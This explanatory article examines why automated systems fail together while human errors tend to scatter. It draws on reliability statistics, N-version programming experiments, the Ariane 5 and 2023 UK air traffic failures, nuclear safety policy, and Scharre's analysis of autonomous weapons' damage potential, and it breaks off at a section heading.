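# Human operators and automated systems in correlated high-stakes failures

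## What does it mean for machines to fail together while people do not?

Failures are correlated when several units fail together more often than they would if they failed independently. The units can be pumps, aircraft, loans, software agents or people. According to a common argument about automation, an automated system can make fewer errors on average than human operators and still be more dangerous, because its copies can all make the same error at once.

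The first half of the claim is that copies of a machine share its errors. If a program mishandles a certain input, every unit running it will do the same, and units that meet the input on the same day fail on the same day. The defence analyst Paul Scharre (2016) gives an example in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*. Eight US Air Force F-22 fighters were crossing the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific when all their onboard computer systems shut down. The Air Force nearly lost the aircraft. Everyone knew that the date line existed, but testing had not revealed how the software would react to it.

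The other half of the argument is that people's errors are scattered. Scharre calls humans "idiosyncratic" and thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of them would make exactly the same mistake. The argument depends on this half as much as the other. If a thousand drivers all misjudge the same icy bend, people fail together too, and the machine with the lower error rate may be the better choice.

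Machines that share models, data, instructions or operating conditions can fail together, making correlated errors without any coordination. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this point about AI in particular.

### Terms

"Operator" can mean the person who does a task, such as driving a car or flying a plane, but in writing on oversight it means the person who supervises a machine doing the task. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines an operator as someone with the training to supervise a system and enough authority to override its decisions. The claim about scattered errors compares machines with people who do the task themselves, while the hope that somebody will catch a machine's failure depends on the people supervising it.

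An automated system performs a task by itself once someone has switched it on. It does not have to use AI. EDPS counts systems that follow predefined rules as automated, and Scharre's examples of systems that run on their own include toasters and thermostats. A fleet is all the units running the same automated system at one time.

Three phrases describe how much say a person has while the machine runs:

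- In the loop: the machine stops and waits for a person's approval before each action.
- On the loop: the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it.
- Out of the loop: the machine acts by itself and nobody can watch it and step in.

These labels don't depend on how clever the machine is. A thermostat in an empty house runs with its owner out of the loop, as Scharre points out, but if the owner can check and change it from a phone, the owner is on the loop. If the thermostat needed the owner's approval before every adjustment, the owner would be in the loop. The labels can also overstate how much control a person has. Someone with a hand near the wheel of a self-driving car in dense, fast traffic is nominally on the loop, but may not have time to do anything useful.

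"Common-cause failure" is a narrower term than "correlated failure". Correlation is a statistical pattern, and a common cause is one possible explanation of it. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which writes standards for electrical equipment, defines common-cause failures as failures of several items from a single cause, when the items would otherwise be considered independent. It warns that such failures make redundancy, the use of spares and backups, less effective. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies this warning to AI safety, arguing that ten protective techniques used together give much less protection if they all fail in the same circumstances. However, *On the definition of common-cause failures*, a technical note in the journal *Nuclear Safety*, observed that the term had no standard definition and meant different things to different people.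 Here it means the failure of two or more units from one shared cause, such as the same software fault.

Units can also fail together because one failure sets off the next. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) contains a theorem about such cascades among AI agents that share tools or credentials. The outcome depends on the branching ratio, which is the average number of further failures that each failure triggers. The cascade stays bounded if this ratio is below one, but it can spread to a large fraction of the agents if the ratio is above one.

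Machines can fail together without being exact copies. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) distinguishes the failure of a single model that many organisations have adopted from the failure of several models together, which can happen when developers train them on similar data or give them similar architectures. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models from different developers make correlated errors, and that the correlation is stronger among models from the same developer.

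### A fleet of 1,000 units

If 1,000 units each have a probability of 0.001 of failing on a given day, the expected number of failures that day is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1. This is true whether the failures are independent or fully shared, because expected values add up no matter how the units depend on one another.

If failures are independent, about 37 percent of days pass with no failure, another 37 percent bring exactly one, and 18 percent bring two. The chance of ten or more in a day is about one in ten million, so the fleet has such a day about once in 25,000 years. If failures are fully shared, nothing fails on 999 days out of 1,000, and every unit fails on the remaining day. The fleet then loses all its units about once every three years, and a day of ten or more failures is some ten thousand times more likely than when failures are independent.

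The shared fleet also looks better most of the time. An inspector who watched it for a month would have a 97 percent chance of seeing no failure, while the independent fleet would have at least one failure on most days. A short record with no failures is therefore weak evidence about a fleet whose units fail together.

If 1,000 people do the same job and err independently with probability 0.002, twice the machines' rate, they average two failures a day to the machines' one. Their chance of ten or more failures in a day is about one in 22,000, while the machines' chance is still one in a thousand because they all fail together. The machines therefore average half as many failures but are about 22 times as likely to have a day with ten or more. These figures assume that the machines' errors are perfectly shared and the people's are perfectly independent.

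### Between independent and fully shared

Real fleets fall somewhere between the two extremes. A formula for the variance, the usual measure of how far the number of failures spreads around its average, covers the whole range:

Variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

N is the number of units, p is the probability that any one of them fails, and r is the correlation between the failures of any two. The correlation is 0 if the two fail independently and 1 if they always fail or survive together. The part before the square brackets, Np(1 − p), is the variance in the number of failures if all units fail independently. Correlation multiplies this variance by the factor in the brackets.

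In the formula, each of the N units contributes its own variance, p(1 − p), plus r times p(1 − p) for each of the N − 1 other units it is paired with. Hisakado, Kitsukawa and Mori, in *Correlated Binomial Models and Correlation Structures*, write the total as Npq + N(N − 1)pq·ρ, with q for 1 − p and ρ for r. The number of pairings grows with the square of the fleet size, so a correlation too small to notice between two units can account for most of the variance in a fleet of a thousand.

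It is easier to understand r as a measure of how much one failure raises the probability of another. If a given unit has failed, the probability that another given unit has also failed rises from p to p + (1 − p)r. When p is 0.001 and r is only 0.01, that probability rises from 0.1 percent to 1.1 percent, so the expected number of failures among the other 999 units is about 11. The table gives the figures for the fleet of 1,000.

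| Correlation r | Standard deviation of the number of failures | Other failures to expect once one given unit has failed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 3.3 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 101 |
| 1 | 32 | 999 |

(The standard deviation is the square root of the variance. It has the advantage of being in units of failures.)

Adding units does not solve the problem when failures are correlated. In a fleet whose units fail independently, the share that fails on a given day varies less as the fleet grows. Its standard deviation falls from 0.1 percentage points with 1,000 units to 0.01 with 100,000, an effect insurers depend on. But with r at 0.01, the standard deviation is about 0.33 percentage points for 1,000 units and never falls below about 0.32, however large the fleet. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* has a similar theorem for AI agents built on one underlying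 model. It shows that pooling the agents does not reduce the reserves needed for the shock they share, even under coherent risk measures, which are rules that never require more reserves for a pooled portfolio than for its parts held separately. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) predicts that the risk also persists as the number of AI agents trading in financial markets grows. Its experiments produced correlated failures in simulated markets, but it leaves that prediction to future tests.

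The formula gives only the spread, and two fleets with the same spread can have quite different worst days. Suppose that both have 1,000 units, p at 0.001 and r at 0.01. In the first fleet, the failure probability drifts from day to day with conditions such as the weather, following the beta-binomial distribution that Hisakado and colleagues derive. Ten or more units fail on nearly 3 percent of days, but losing the whole fleet is practically impossible. In the second fleet, units fail independently except when a rare fault strikes them all. Ten or more units fail on only about one day in 100,000, and on those days all 1,000 units almost always fail. Assessing the risk of catastrophe therefore requires knowing what produces the correlation as well as how large it is.

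### When correlation matters

Correlated failures often do no more harm on average than independent ones. If harm simply adds up, so that the thousandth failure does as much harm as the first, expected harm depends only on the expected number of failures, which correlation does not change. For example, a company whose vending machines sometimes swallow a coin will refund the same amount in the long run whether the machines jam one at a time or all together, although its refunds will vary more from month to month. Correlation makes things worse only if at least one of three further conditions holds.

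Failing together can do more damage when harm grows faster than the number of failures. If one supermarket till breaks down, the queues get a little longer, but if every till breaks down, the shop shuts. Suppose harm equals the square of the number of failures. Expected harm is then the variance of that number plus the square of its average, which comes to about 2 for a fleet of 1,000 machines that fail independently and 1,000 for a fleet that always fails together. Hacker and colleagues include harm that exceeds the sum of its individual impacts among their four criteria for systemic risk.

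Harm can also grow more slowly than the number of simultaneous failures. Ten faulty smoke alarms in a block of flats get everyone out of bed ten times if they go off on different nights, but only once if they all go off together. Correlation reduces the expected harm in this case. The argument against machines that fail together therefore depends on the task, and anyone who makes it should explain how harm grows with the number of simultaneous failures.

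Shared rescue capacity is another condition. Suppose a breakdown service has five tow trucks and 1,000 members, each with a 0.001 chance of a flat battery on a given morning. If batteries fail independently, more than five members call on about six mornings in 10,000, usually leaving one member without a truck. If one hard frost flattens every battery or none, the trucks are overwhelmed on ten mornings in 10,000, and each time 995 members are left waiting. Averaged over all mornings, about 0.0007 members are stranded in the independent case and 0.995 in the shared one, more than a thousand times as many. The average number of flat batteries is the same in both cases, and each one is no worse in itself. More members are stranded because the service has only enough trucks for ordinary mornings.

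The remaining condition is that the result cannot be undone. If a gardener gives the wrong feed to a few plants of an old family tomato variety, they can save seed from the others. If the whole row gets the same feed and dies, the variety is gone. Scattered failures leave survivors to rebuild from, and usually time to respond, since the first dead plant is a warning about the feed. Irreversible loss also makes averages misleading, because a business can make up for a bad day over the ordinary days that follow only if it survives it.

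Irreversibility is also among the criteria of Hacker and colleagues. According to another theorem in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a fleet's irreversible harm has a minimum that cannot be lowered by changing the fleet's size or by adding detective controls, which find trouble after it has begun. Controls that work before the act, such as a person's approval, are not subject to this limit, but they take time and money, so deciding whether they are worthwhile requires a break-even calculation.

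## How did engineers learn that backups fail together?

Engineers who cannot make a part reliable enough often install two. Suppose a pump fails to start once in every 1,000 times it is needed. Two pumps of the same kind should both fail only once in a million times (1,000 × 1,000), and three should all fail only once in a billion, but only if the pumps fail independently. Under that condition, mediocre parts can make a very reliable system.

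### The beta factor

Nuclear engineers had good reason to doubt that backups fail independently. Two pumps in one basement can flood on the same night, and a technician who fits the wrong seal to one will probably fit it to the other. *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1989), a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) manual for risk analysts, later distinguished the root cause of a failure from the coupling mechanism that spreads it to other equipment. Couplings can be functional, as when two pumps depend on one power supply; spatial, as when they share a basement; or human, as when the same people design, install or maintain both.

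Karl Fleming, one of the manual's writers, had proposed a simple way to count shared failures in the 1970s. Let p be the probability that a unit fails on demand, and let β (beta) be the fraction of its failures that come from a cause it shares with the other unit. Then, very nearly:

P(both fail) = βp + [(1 − β)p]²

The first term is the chance that a shared cause disables both pumps. The second is the chance that each fails separately on the same demand. With p at 0.001 and β at 0.1, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is 0.00000081, so the pair fails about once in 10,000 demands. That is a hundred times as often as one in a million, even though nine out of ten failures of each pump are unrelated to the other pump. A β of 0.1 is equivalent to a correlation r of about 0.1, the measure used earlier for fleets.

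Almost all of the pair's failures now come from shared causes, which changes what is worth spending money on. Making each pump twice as reliable only halves the pair's failure rate, whereas it would cut the rate to a quarter if the pumps failed independently. Adding a third identical pump barely helps, because in the model a shared cause disables every unit. Moving the second pump to another building, or giving it to another maintenance crew, may do more good than either, because it reduces beta.

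The assumption that a shared cause always disables every unit is too pessimistic for large groups, and later models allow it to disable only some of them. All of these models need numerical inputs. Analysts estimate beta from records of past failures, and since any one plant has few failures of several units at once, they usually have to pool records from many plants that differ in design and upkeep.

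### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Pumps at least wear out at different times, but software doesn't wear out, and every copy of a program has the same faults. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini point out in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) that adding identical copies therefore gives no guarantee against design faults.

Identical copies of a program can still protect a system from many failures. Littlewood and colleagues cite records from Tandem, a maker of fault-tolerant computers, whose systems ran two copies of the same software on loosely linked machines. These systems survived 82 percent of software failures. Many software failures occur only when a computer is in a particular internal state, and the two machines were rarely in the same state at the same time. But a second copy does not help when a fault depends only on an input that both copies receive.

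In the late 1970s, computer scientists proposed a remedy called N-version programming. Separate teams write N programs from one specification, the programs all run on the same inputs, and a voter takes the majority answer. Some supporters thought each program could then be less reliable than a program running alone would need to be, and one suggested buying software by mail order from hobbyists.

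Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Students at two American universities, nine in Virginia and 18 in California, each wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether a simplified anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with one another and gave each student 15 sets of sample data for debugging. Every program then had to pass 200 random tests. Each program got a different set so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from all of them.

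After that, all 27 programs ran on the same one million random inputs. The researchers compared the programs' answers with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests. Because each input represented an unusual radar event, they estimated that a million inputs corresponded to about 20 years of service.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs. Independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced about 126 such inputs. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, and anything above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 percent confidence level. Three or more programs failed together on 704 inputs, compared with less than one expected under independence, and eight programs failed together on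 two inputs.

Programs written at different universities failed together, so a shared teacher doesn't explain the coincident failures. One Virginia program failed 2,297 times and one California program failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, the two would have failed together about twice, but they did so 325 times.

Some of the shared mistakes were easy to understand once found. The programs had to check whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is either 180 degrees or zero, and more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically correct but goes wrong in borderline cases because computers round numbers. The programmers gave surprisingly similar answers when Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the task had been hardest.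 Because people working separately made these coinciding errors, the experiment bears on whether human errors are independent, as well as on software.

The extra programs still helped. According to a table the two researchers published later, a single program failed on average about 700 times in a million, while a majority vote of three programs failed about 40 times, less than a fifteenth as often. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed only about once in a million. These figures are averages, but a buyer gets one particular trio, and Littlewood and colleagues note that some trios were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

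### The dispute over the experiment

Critics attacked the experiment for years. Nearly all of them came from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), where Algirdas Avizienis had done much to develop N-version programming. Knight and Leveson quote the objections and answer them one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990).

Avizienis and his former students argued that the programs were classroom work, with a short specification, casual methods and too little testing. They believed a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In UCLA's own experiment, paid two-person teams wrote six programs. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

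Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults does not test independence. A voter compares outputs, so the relevant measure is whether programs fail on the same input, which can happen even when their faults are quite different. In their own data, programs had failed together because of faults in seemingly unrelated parts of the code. The UCLA group had published no failure rates for its six programs, so its published results did not test independence. UCLA's specification was also ten times as long, partly because it prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which left the teams less room to differ.

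The criticism about students is harder to dismiss. The programs were small, at most about a thousand lines, and 21 of the 27 programmers had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees. Professionals might have made fewer errors, but those errors would not necessarily have coincided less often. Knight and Leveson suspected that beginners' mistakes would be more random. One participant with more than ten years of professional experience wrote a program whose failures coincided with those of a program written by a student with no professional experience.

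The best answer to the critics came from repeating the experiment. Four universities took part in a NASA study that produced 20 programs from one specification, and one of the critics, John Kelly, worked on it. Eckhardt and colleagues reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* that these programs did not fail independently either. Voting helped again, cutting the average failure rate from 0.006 for one program to 0.0002 for groups of three.

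### Why programmers working apart fail together

A theory explaining these results had appeared before the full report of the experiment. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed that programs can fail together even if their programmers work in complete isolation. Similarly, two pupils who sit an exam in different rooms cannot copy from each other, but both are still likely to get the hardest question wrong.

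Of all the programs that people might write for a task, a share θ(x) would fail on input x. This share is the difficulty of the input. A program picked at random fails on a random input with probability p, which is the average of θ over all inputs.

Now pick two programs, each without regard to the other. On one particular input x, both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x), since the choice of the first program has no bearing on the second. The probability that both fail on a random input is therefore the average of θ². The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so the average of θ² is p² plus the variance of θ:

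P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ)

A variance cannot be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. If some inputs are harder than others, the two programs fail together more often than independence predicts. When one program fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the other program is more likely to have failed too.

Suppose that every program handles 99 percent of inputs correctly, and that each of the remaining inputs makes one program in ten fail. Then p is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, and the average of θ² is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The pair fails once in 10,000 demands, as the pumps do, although no accident or mistake links the two programs. The table shows how often all the units fail on the same demand, and the two cases differ once a third unit is added.

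| Units, each failing once in 1,000 demands | Independent | Beta factor of 0.1 | One input in 100 is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | about 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

Adding backup units helps when they fail together because some situations are harder than others, but not when a shared cause disables them all. Even when it helps, each added unit brings a tenfold improvement rather than the thousandfold improvement expected if failures were independent.

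A majority vote works only when most of the programs are right, and on the hardest inputs most may be wrong. If 60 percent of possible programs fail on an input, a single program fails on it 60 percent of the time, but a vote of three fails about 65 percent of the time, and the failure rate approaches 100 percent as more programs vote. A larger panel can therefore do worse on these inputs while doing better on easier ones.

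In practice, nobody can measure θ for a new task, because finding out how hard each input is would take a large number of separately written programs. Littlewood and colleagues conclude only that when two programs each fail once in 1,000 demands, engineers cannot assume that the pair fails once in a million and have to test the two together.

### Different methods

Eckhardt and Lee's programmers all come from the same pool. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, asked what happens if the two programs come from different pools, for instance because the teams must use different programming languages or testing methods. Each method, A and B, then has its own difficulty function, and the average of their product gives:

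P(both fail) = p(A) × p(B) + Cov(θ(A), θ(B))

The covariance measures whether the same inputs are hard for both methods. If they are, it is positive and the pair does worse than independence. If difficulty for one method says nothing about difficulty for the other, it is zero. It is negative if inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, and then the pair is better than independent. (The formula does not require the second channel to be a program, so it can also describe a person checking a machine.)

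Negative covariance can lower the chance of a joint failure by less than positive covariance can raise it. Suppose that both methods have a failure probability of 0.001. If their failures were independent, they would fail together about once in a million demands. At best they never fail together, which prevents that one failure in a million. At worst they always fail together, which adds almost one joint failure per thousand demands. A designer's main aim is therefore to keep the covariance close to zero, and negative covariance is a small bonus.

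There is little evidence of negative covariance in real systems. Littlewood and Miller applied their model to Knight and Leveson's data and found a positive correlation. They found a negative one in another experiment with deliberately planted errors, but Littlewood and colleagues call that case rather contrived and see no way to justify assuming negative covariance in a real application. Also, if method B produces much less reliable programs than method A, two programs written with A may make a safer pair than one of each, no matter how different the inputs on which A and B programs tend to fail.

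Testing could settle the matter only for modest reliability targets. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that a system must run for about 46,000 hours without failing to give 99 percent confidence that it averages 10,000 hours between failures. The usual target for an airliner's critical systems is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the same rule, that would take 4.6 billion hours of testing, or a year on half a million computers. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent at this level of reliability, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to justify it either.

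Aircraft makers drew different lessons from this. Airbus used diverse software in the flight controls of its A320 family. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted the conversations between software and system engineers that help guard against mistakes in the requirements. Both companies used more than one type of processor.

Cost had always been another objection to N-version programming, since writing N programs costs roughly N times as much as writing one. Language models have now made programs cheap to write, and people are experimenting with many versions again, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

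### Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996. It carried two inertial reference systems, which measure a rocket's position and movement, so that the second could take over if the first failed. Both had the same hardware and software. According to Tim Furniss in *Flight International*, the equipment came from the older Ariane 4, and nobody had tested it for the new rocket's launch conditions.

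The software included an alignment function, which prepares the unit before launch. On Ariane 5 it had no purpose after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds because Ariane 4 had once needed it. The function converted a number related to horizontal speed into a format with a maximum of 32,767. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, and about half a minute after lift-off the number became too large.

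The backup unit stopped first, on the conversion error, and the active unit stopped on the same error within a fraction of a second. The flight computer had no working unit to switch to. It also processed a diagnostic message from the failed unit as flight data, and ordered a correction for a deviation that had not happened. According to ESA's *Ariane 501 presentation of Inquiry Board report* (1996), the nozzles of the two boosters and then of the main engine swivelled to their extreme positions, and the rocket veered abruptly. As the boosters tore away from the core, the rocket destroyed itself at about 3,700 metres, as it was designed to.

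The units had shut themselves down by design. After an internal error, a unit's software was to record the error and stop the processor, on the assumption that the hardware had broken and the other unit was healthy. This is sensible if failures are random. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the decision to a habit in the Ariane programme of considering only random hardware failures. Because both units had the same design fault, an error in a function that nobody needed shut them both down, and the rocket was lost.

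Having two teams write the software separately might not have saved the Ariane 5 flight. If both had received the Ariane 4 requirements, both might have allowed the same range for horizontal speed. The remedies in ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* include switching off the alignment function immediately after lift-off, testing the complete system with realistic flight data, and requiring every sensor to keep sending its best estimate.

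### The UK air traffic failure of 2023

On the morning of 28 August 2023, a busy public holiday, NATS, the company that runs most of the UK's air traffic control, received a flight plan for an airliner flying from Los Angeles to Paris across British airspace. To work out which part of the route lay in UK airspace, NATS's software searched the plan for the point where the aircraft would leave it. Two waypoints in the plan had the same three-letter code, one in North Dakota and the other in Normandy. The software picked the wrong one and produced a route that made no sense.

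The primary system stopped to avoid passing unreliable data to controllers. Computer Weekly's *Final report on Nats calls for improvements to contingency process* explains that the backup was there to take over seamlessly. It did take over, but it read the same flight plan and stopped for the same reason. Both systems were out of action within 20 seconds.

The flight plan was valid, although Computer Weekly calls it "incorrectly formatted". According to Aviation News' *UK CAA publishes 2023 NATS failure interim report*, the official finding attributed the failure to the software's inability to process the plan. This matters for preventing a repeat, because rejecting badly formatted plans does not protect against a valid plan that the software cannot handle, which can arrive on any day. NATS said the system had processed more than 15 million plans without encountering this combination.

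Controllers could still see the aircraft in the air, and NATS's systems held about four hours of flight data. Once that ran out, staff had to enter flight plans by hand, which was far slower, so NATS limited the number of flights. Restoring the software took most of the working day. Newswav's *Engineer's password problem contributed to air traffic control failure* (2024) reports that an engineer on site began checks at once, but 34 minutes passed before anyone contacted a more senior colleague. The system could not readily verify the colleague's password for a remote login. About 700,000 passengers had flights cancelled or delayed.

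Ariane 5 had no other way to steer once both units had stopped, but NATS had people who could do the software's job by hand. They worked slowly, and the resulting backlog grounded many passengers, but they did not share the software's fault, and the aircraft stayed safe. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) led to 34 recommendations, many of them about recovering faster and looking after passengers better.

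### Digital controls in nuclear plants

A nuclear reactor's protection system shuts the reactor down when something goes wrong. It typically has several channels that take the same measurements and vote, so that one broken sensor or circuit cannot prevent a shutdown. Older plants used analogue electronics for these channels. Replacing them with computers has many benefits, but usually puts the same software in every channel. Zhang, Bao and colleagues' *An Integrated Risk Assessment Process of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems* gives this similarity as the reason design flaws could threaten a whole plant. NRC guidance for reviewers also describes how a hidden design defect can remain in every channel until one set of conditions triggers it in all of them.

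In 1993, the NRC adopted a policy on backups failing together. Its first two points, as quoted in NRC slides, require an applicant to assess the diversity of a proposed system and to analyse what a common failure would do in each type of accident in the plant's safety analysis. If such a failure could disable a safety function, the third point requires a diverse means of protection that is unlikely to fail for the same reason. The fourth requires displays and controls in the main control room that let operators start critical safety functions by hand.

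In Littlewood and Miller's formula, even a mediocre second channel greatly reduces the chance of losing both, provided that it doesn't fail on the same occasions as the first. The policy therefore doesn't need operators to be more reliable than computers. The displays do have to be independent of the protection computers, because an operator who relies on a screen fed by the faulty software may see nothing wrong and leave the switch alone.

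Diverse equipment, however, costs money, adds parts to maintain, and creates more ways for something to go wrong. In August 2022 the NRC's staff asked the commissioners to let applicants use risk estimates to decide how much diverse equipment a plant needs, as an alternative to the existing approach. Dorman (2022), in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, says that this could include having no diverse automatic system. The commissioners approved an expanded policy in May 2023.

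Applicants can now rely on measures other than diversity if they show that these are adequate, and the proof required depends on the level of risk. Independent manual controls in the control room remain the standard requirement, and an applicant may propose something else only if the plant would be comparably safe without them.

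## Where did the comparison with human operators come from?

The comparison with human operators came from aviation psychology, sociology and the debate over autonomous weapons. Scharre stated it most clearly in his 2016 report on those weapons. Engineers who studied backups mostly compared machines with other machines.

### Fitts's list

In 1951 the US National Research Council published a report on how people and machines should share the work of air traffic control. The psychologist Paul Fitts edited it, and its short summary of what each did better became known as Fitts's list. People were better than the machines of the day at noticing faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, remembering large amounts of information for a long time, reasoning from examples to general rules, and exercising judgment. Machines were better at responding quickly and with precisely controlled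 force, repeating routine work, holding information briefly and then erasing it, calculating, and doing many things at once.

Some of these entries are out of date, since software now recognises many patterns and retrieves facts better than most people. But the idea that machines should do routine work and people should handle the unexpected has lasted. Scharre draws almost the same contrast 65 years later, crediting automation with precision, reliability and speed, and people with the flexibility to adapt to new situations.

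Fitts compared one person with one machine. Consistency is an advantage in a single machine, but it also makes a fleet of them fail together. One air traffic controller who improvises instead of following procedure may well cause an accident, but a thousand controllers who each improvise are unlikely to all choose the same bad solution.

### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that technologies that are both complex and tightly coupled will have accidents nobody foresees, however careful their designers and operators are. In a complex system, the parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, there is so little slack between the parts that one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in. Perrow classed nuclear plants as both complex and tightly coupled, universities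 as complex but loosely coupled, and dams as tightly coupled but simple.

Perrow's main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. As Scharre retells it, a leaky seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that supplied cooling water. Emergency pumps started, but somebody had left a valve closed on their line, and a repair tag covered the light that would have shown this. When the pressure rose, a relief valve opened and stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators found the closed valve after eight minutes and the stuck one after two hours and 20 minutes.

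In this accident, several unrelated parts failed in one plant while other plants ran normally, whereas in a fleet failure the same part fails in many units. Perrow's theory still supports the argument about fleets, because if testing cannot reveal every harmful interaction, a fleet will probably enter service with an unknown shared fault. The theory also gives a reason to doubt that people can intervene successfully, since they may not understand what is happening until it is too late.

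Other researchers object that some organisations run dangerous technology for decades with very few accidents. Scharre gives the US Navy's submarine service as an example. It lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, then introduced a strict safety programme covering design, materials and testing. Over the next forty years it lost no submarine certified under the programme. Scharre doubts that armed forces in many countries could take the same care with every autonomous weapon.

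The political scientist Scott Sagan applied Perrow's ideas to nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). In 2014, John Borrie, a researcher at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), addressed catastrophic accidents in complex systems as part of the debate over autonomous weapons. The agenda of UNIDIR's October event, *Weapons, technology and human control* (2014), lists his talk on how such accidents bear on "meaningful human control", the phrase diplomats use for the control people should keep over autonomous weapons. A month later, in *A Limit to Safety*, Borrie (2014) argued that nuclear weapons carry a significant risk of accident because deterrence requires their control systems to be complex and tightly coupled.

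Diplomats had mostly discussed who would be legally responsible when an autonomous weapon attacked the wrong target. Borrie (2016), in *Unintentional risks*, also treated these weapons as a safety problem, and asked how they might endanger people by behaving in ways that neither their designers nor their operators intended.

### Damage potential

In a report that Borrie commented on, Scharre compares autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets by themselves, with weapons that need a person to approve each target. He leaves law and ethics aside and assumes that the autonomous weapon works properly under most conditions, so his argument is about what happens on the rare occasions when it fails.

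People can control a machine by predicting what it will do and using it only where it works, or by correcting it once it goes wrong. The more complex the machine, the harder it is to predict, so more depends on correction. Scharre calls the harm that a failing machine could do before a person can correct it its damage potential. For a weapon, this depends on several factors:

- how dangerous the task is, given the weapon's warhead and the kind of target it attacks
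- how long it takes from the start of the failure until someone corrects it
- how quickly the weapon attacks one target after another
- how much ammunition it carries
- how far it can travel

An intercontinental bomber with 40,000 pounds of bombs could do much more damage than a small drone with a pistol, even if both are fully autonomous. The number of weapons of the same type in use at once also matters, because a flaw in one is likely to be in all of them.

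Scharre doesn't give a formula, but the factors combine roughly like this:

Damage potential = number of units × wrong attacks per unit × harm per attack

The number of wrong attacks each unit makes is its rate of attack multiplied by the time to correction, up to the limit of its ammunition. Suppose 40 drones each carry six missiles and fire one every ten minutes, and a fault makes them all mistake friendly radars for enemy ones. If supervisors stop every drone after half an hour, the fleet will have fired about 120 missiles at the wrong targets. If nobody can reach the drones, the fleet will fire all 240. If each drone needs approval before every attack, and its operator stops it after seeing the first mistake, the fleet will fire at most 40.

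Making the fault less likely changes none of these numbers, so a low failure rate alone does not show that a weapon is safe.

### One targeting fault in four weapons

To show what autonomy adds, Scharre imagines four weapons that attack radars, all with the same fault in their targeting software, which mistakes friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars. Two of the weapons exist. The HARM is a missile that homes in on a radar's signal, and the Harpy circles over an area until it finds a radar and then dives into it. The other two are hypothetical drones that fire missiles and return to base.

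| Weapon | How it reaches a target | What the fault can do |
|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | A person fires it at a known or likely radar, and it flies for about four and a half minutes | Hit one wrong object, if one is in its narrow field of view; the operator can then stop firing |
| Harpy | A person launches it towards an area, which it searches for more than two and a half hours | Hit one wrong object per weapon; it may be impossible to recall those already in the air |
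| Drone that needs approval | It searches a wide area, but a person approves each target | Probably waste one missile before the operator halts the attacks |
| Drone that needs no approval | It searches for perhaps 8 to 24 hours and attacks by itself | Hit one wrong object after another until its missiles run out |

The software is equally bad in all four, but the harm differs greatly, and so does the chance of an error. A Harpy searches a wider area for longer than a HARM, so it is more likely to come across something it mistakes for a target.

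The operators also make different decisions. Someone firing a HARM can consider whether that particular radar is next to a school, whereas someone launching a Harpy can judge only whether attacking radars somewhere in the area is acceptable. Because a drone comes back, commanders might send it on patrol during a crisis, before fighting begins, and a drone that needs no approval to attack could then start the fighting by itself.

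This comparison supports only one part of the wider argument, that a pause for approval limits the harm. It doesn't show whether people would pick out targets better or make more varied mistakes, because the same machine picks out targets for all four weapons. The pause helps only if the operator finds out what the last missile hit. If nobody learns that the first target was a friendly radar, the operator may approve the next target as well.

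### Fleets and human variety

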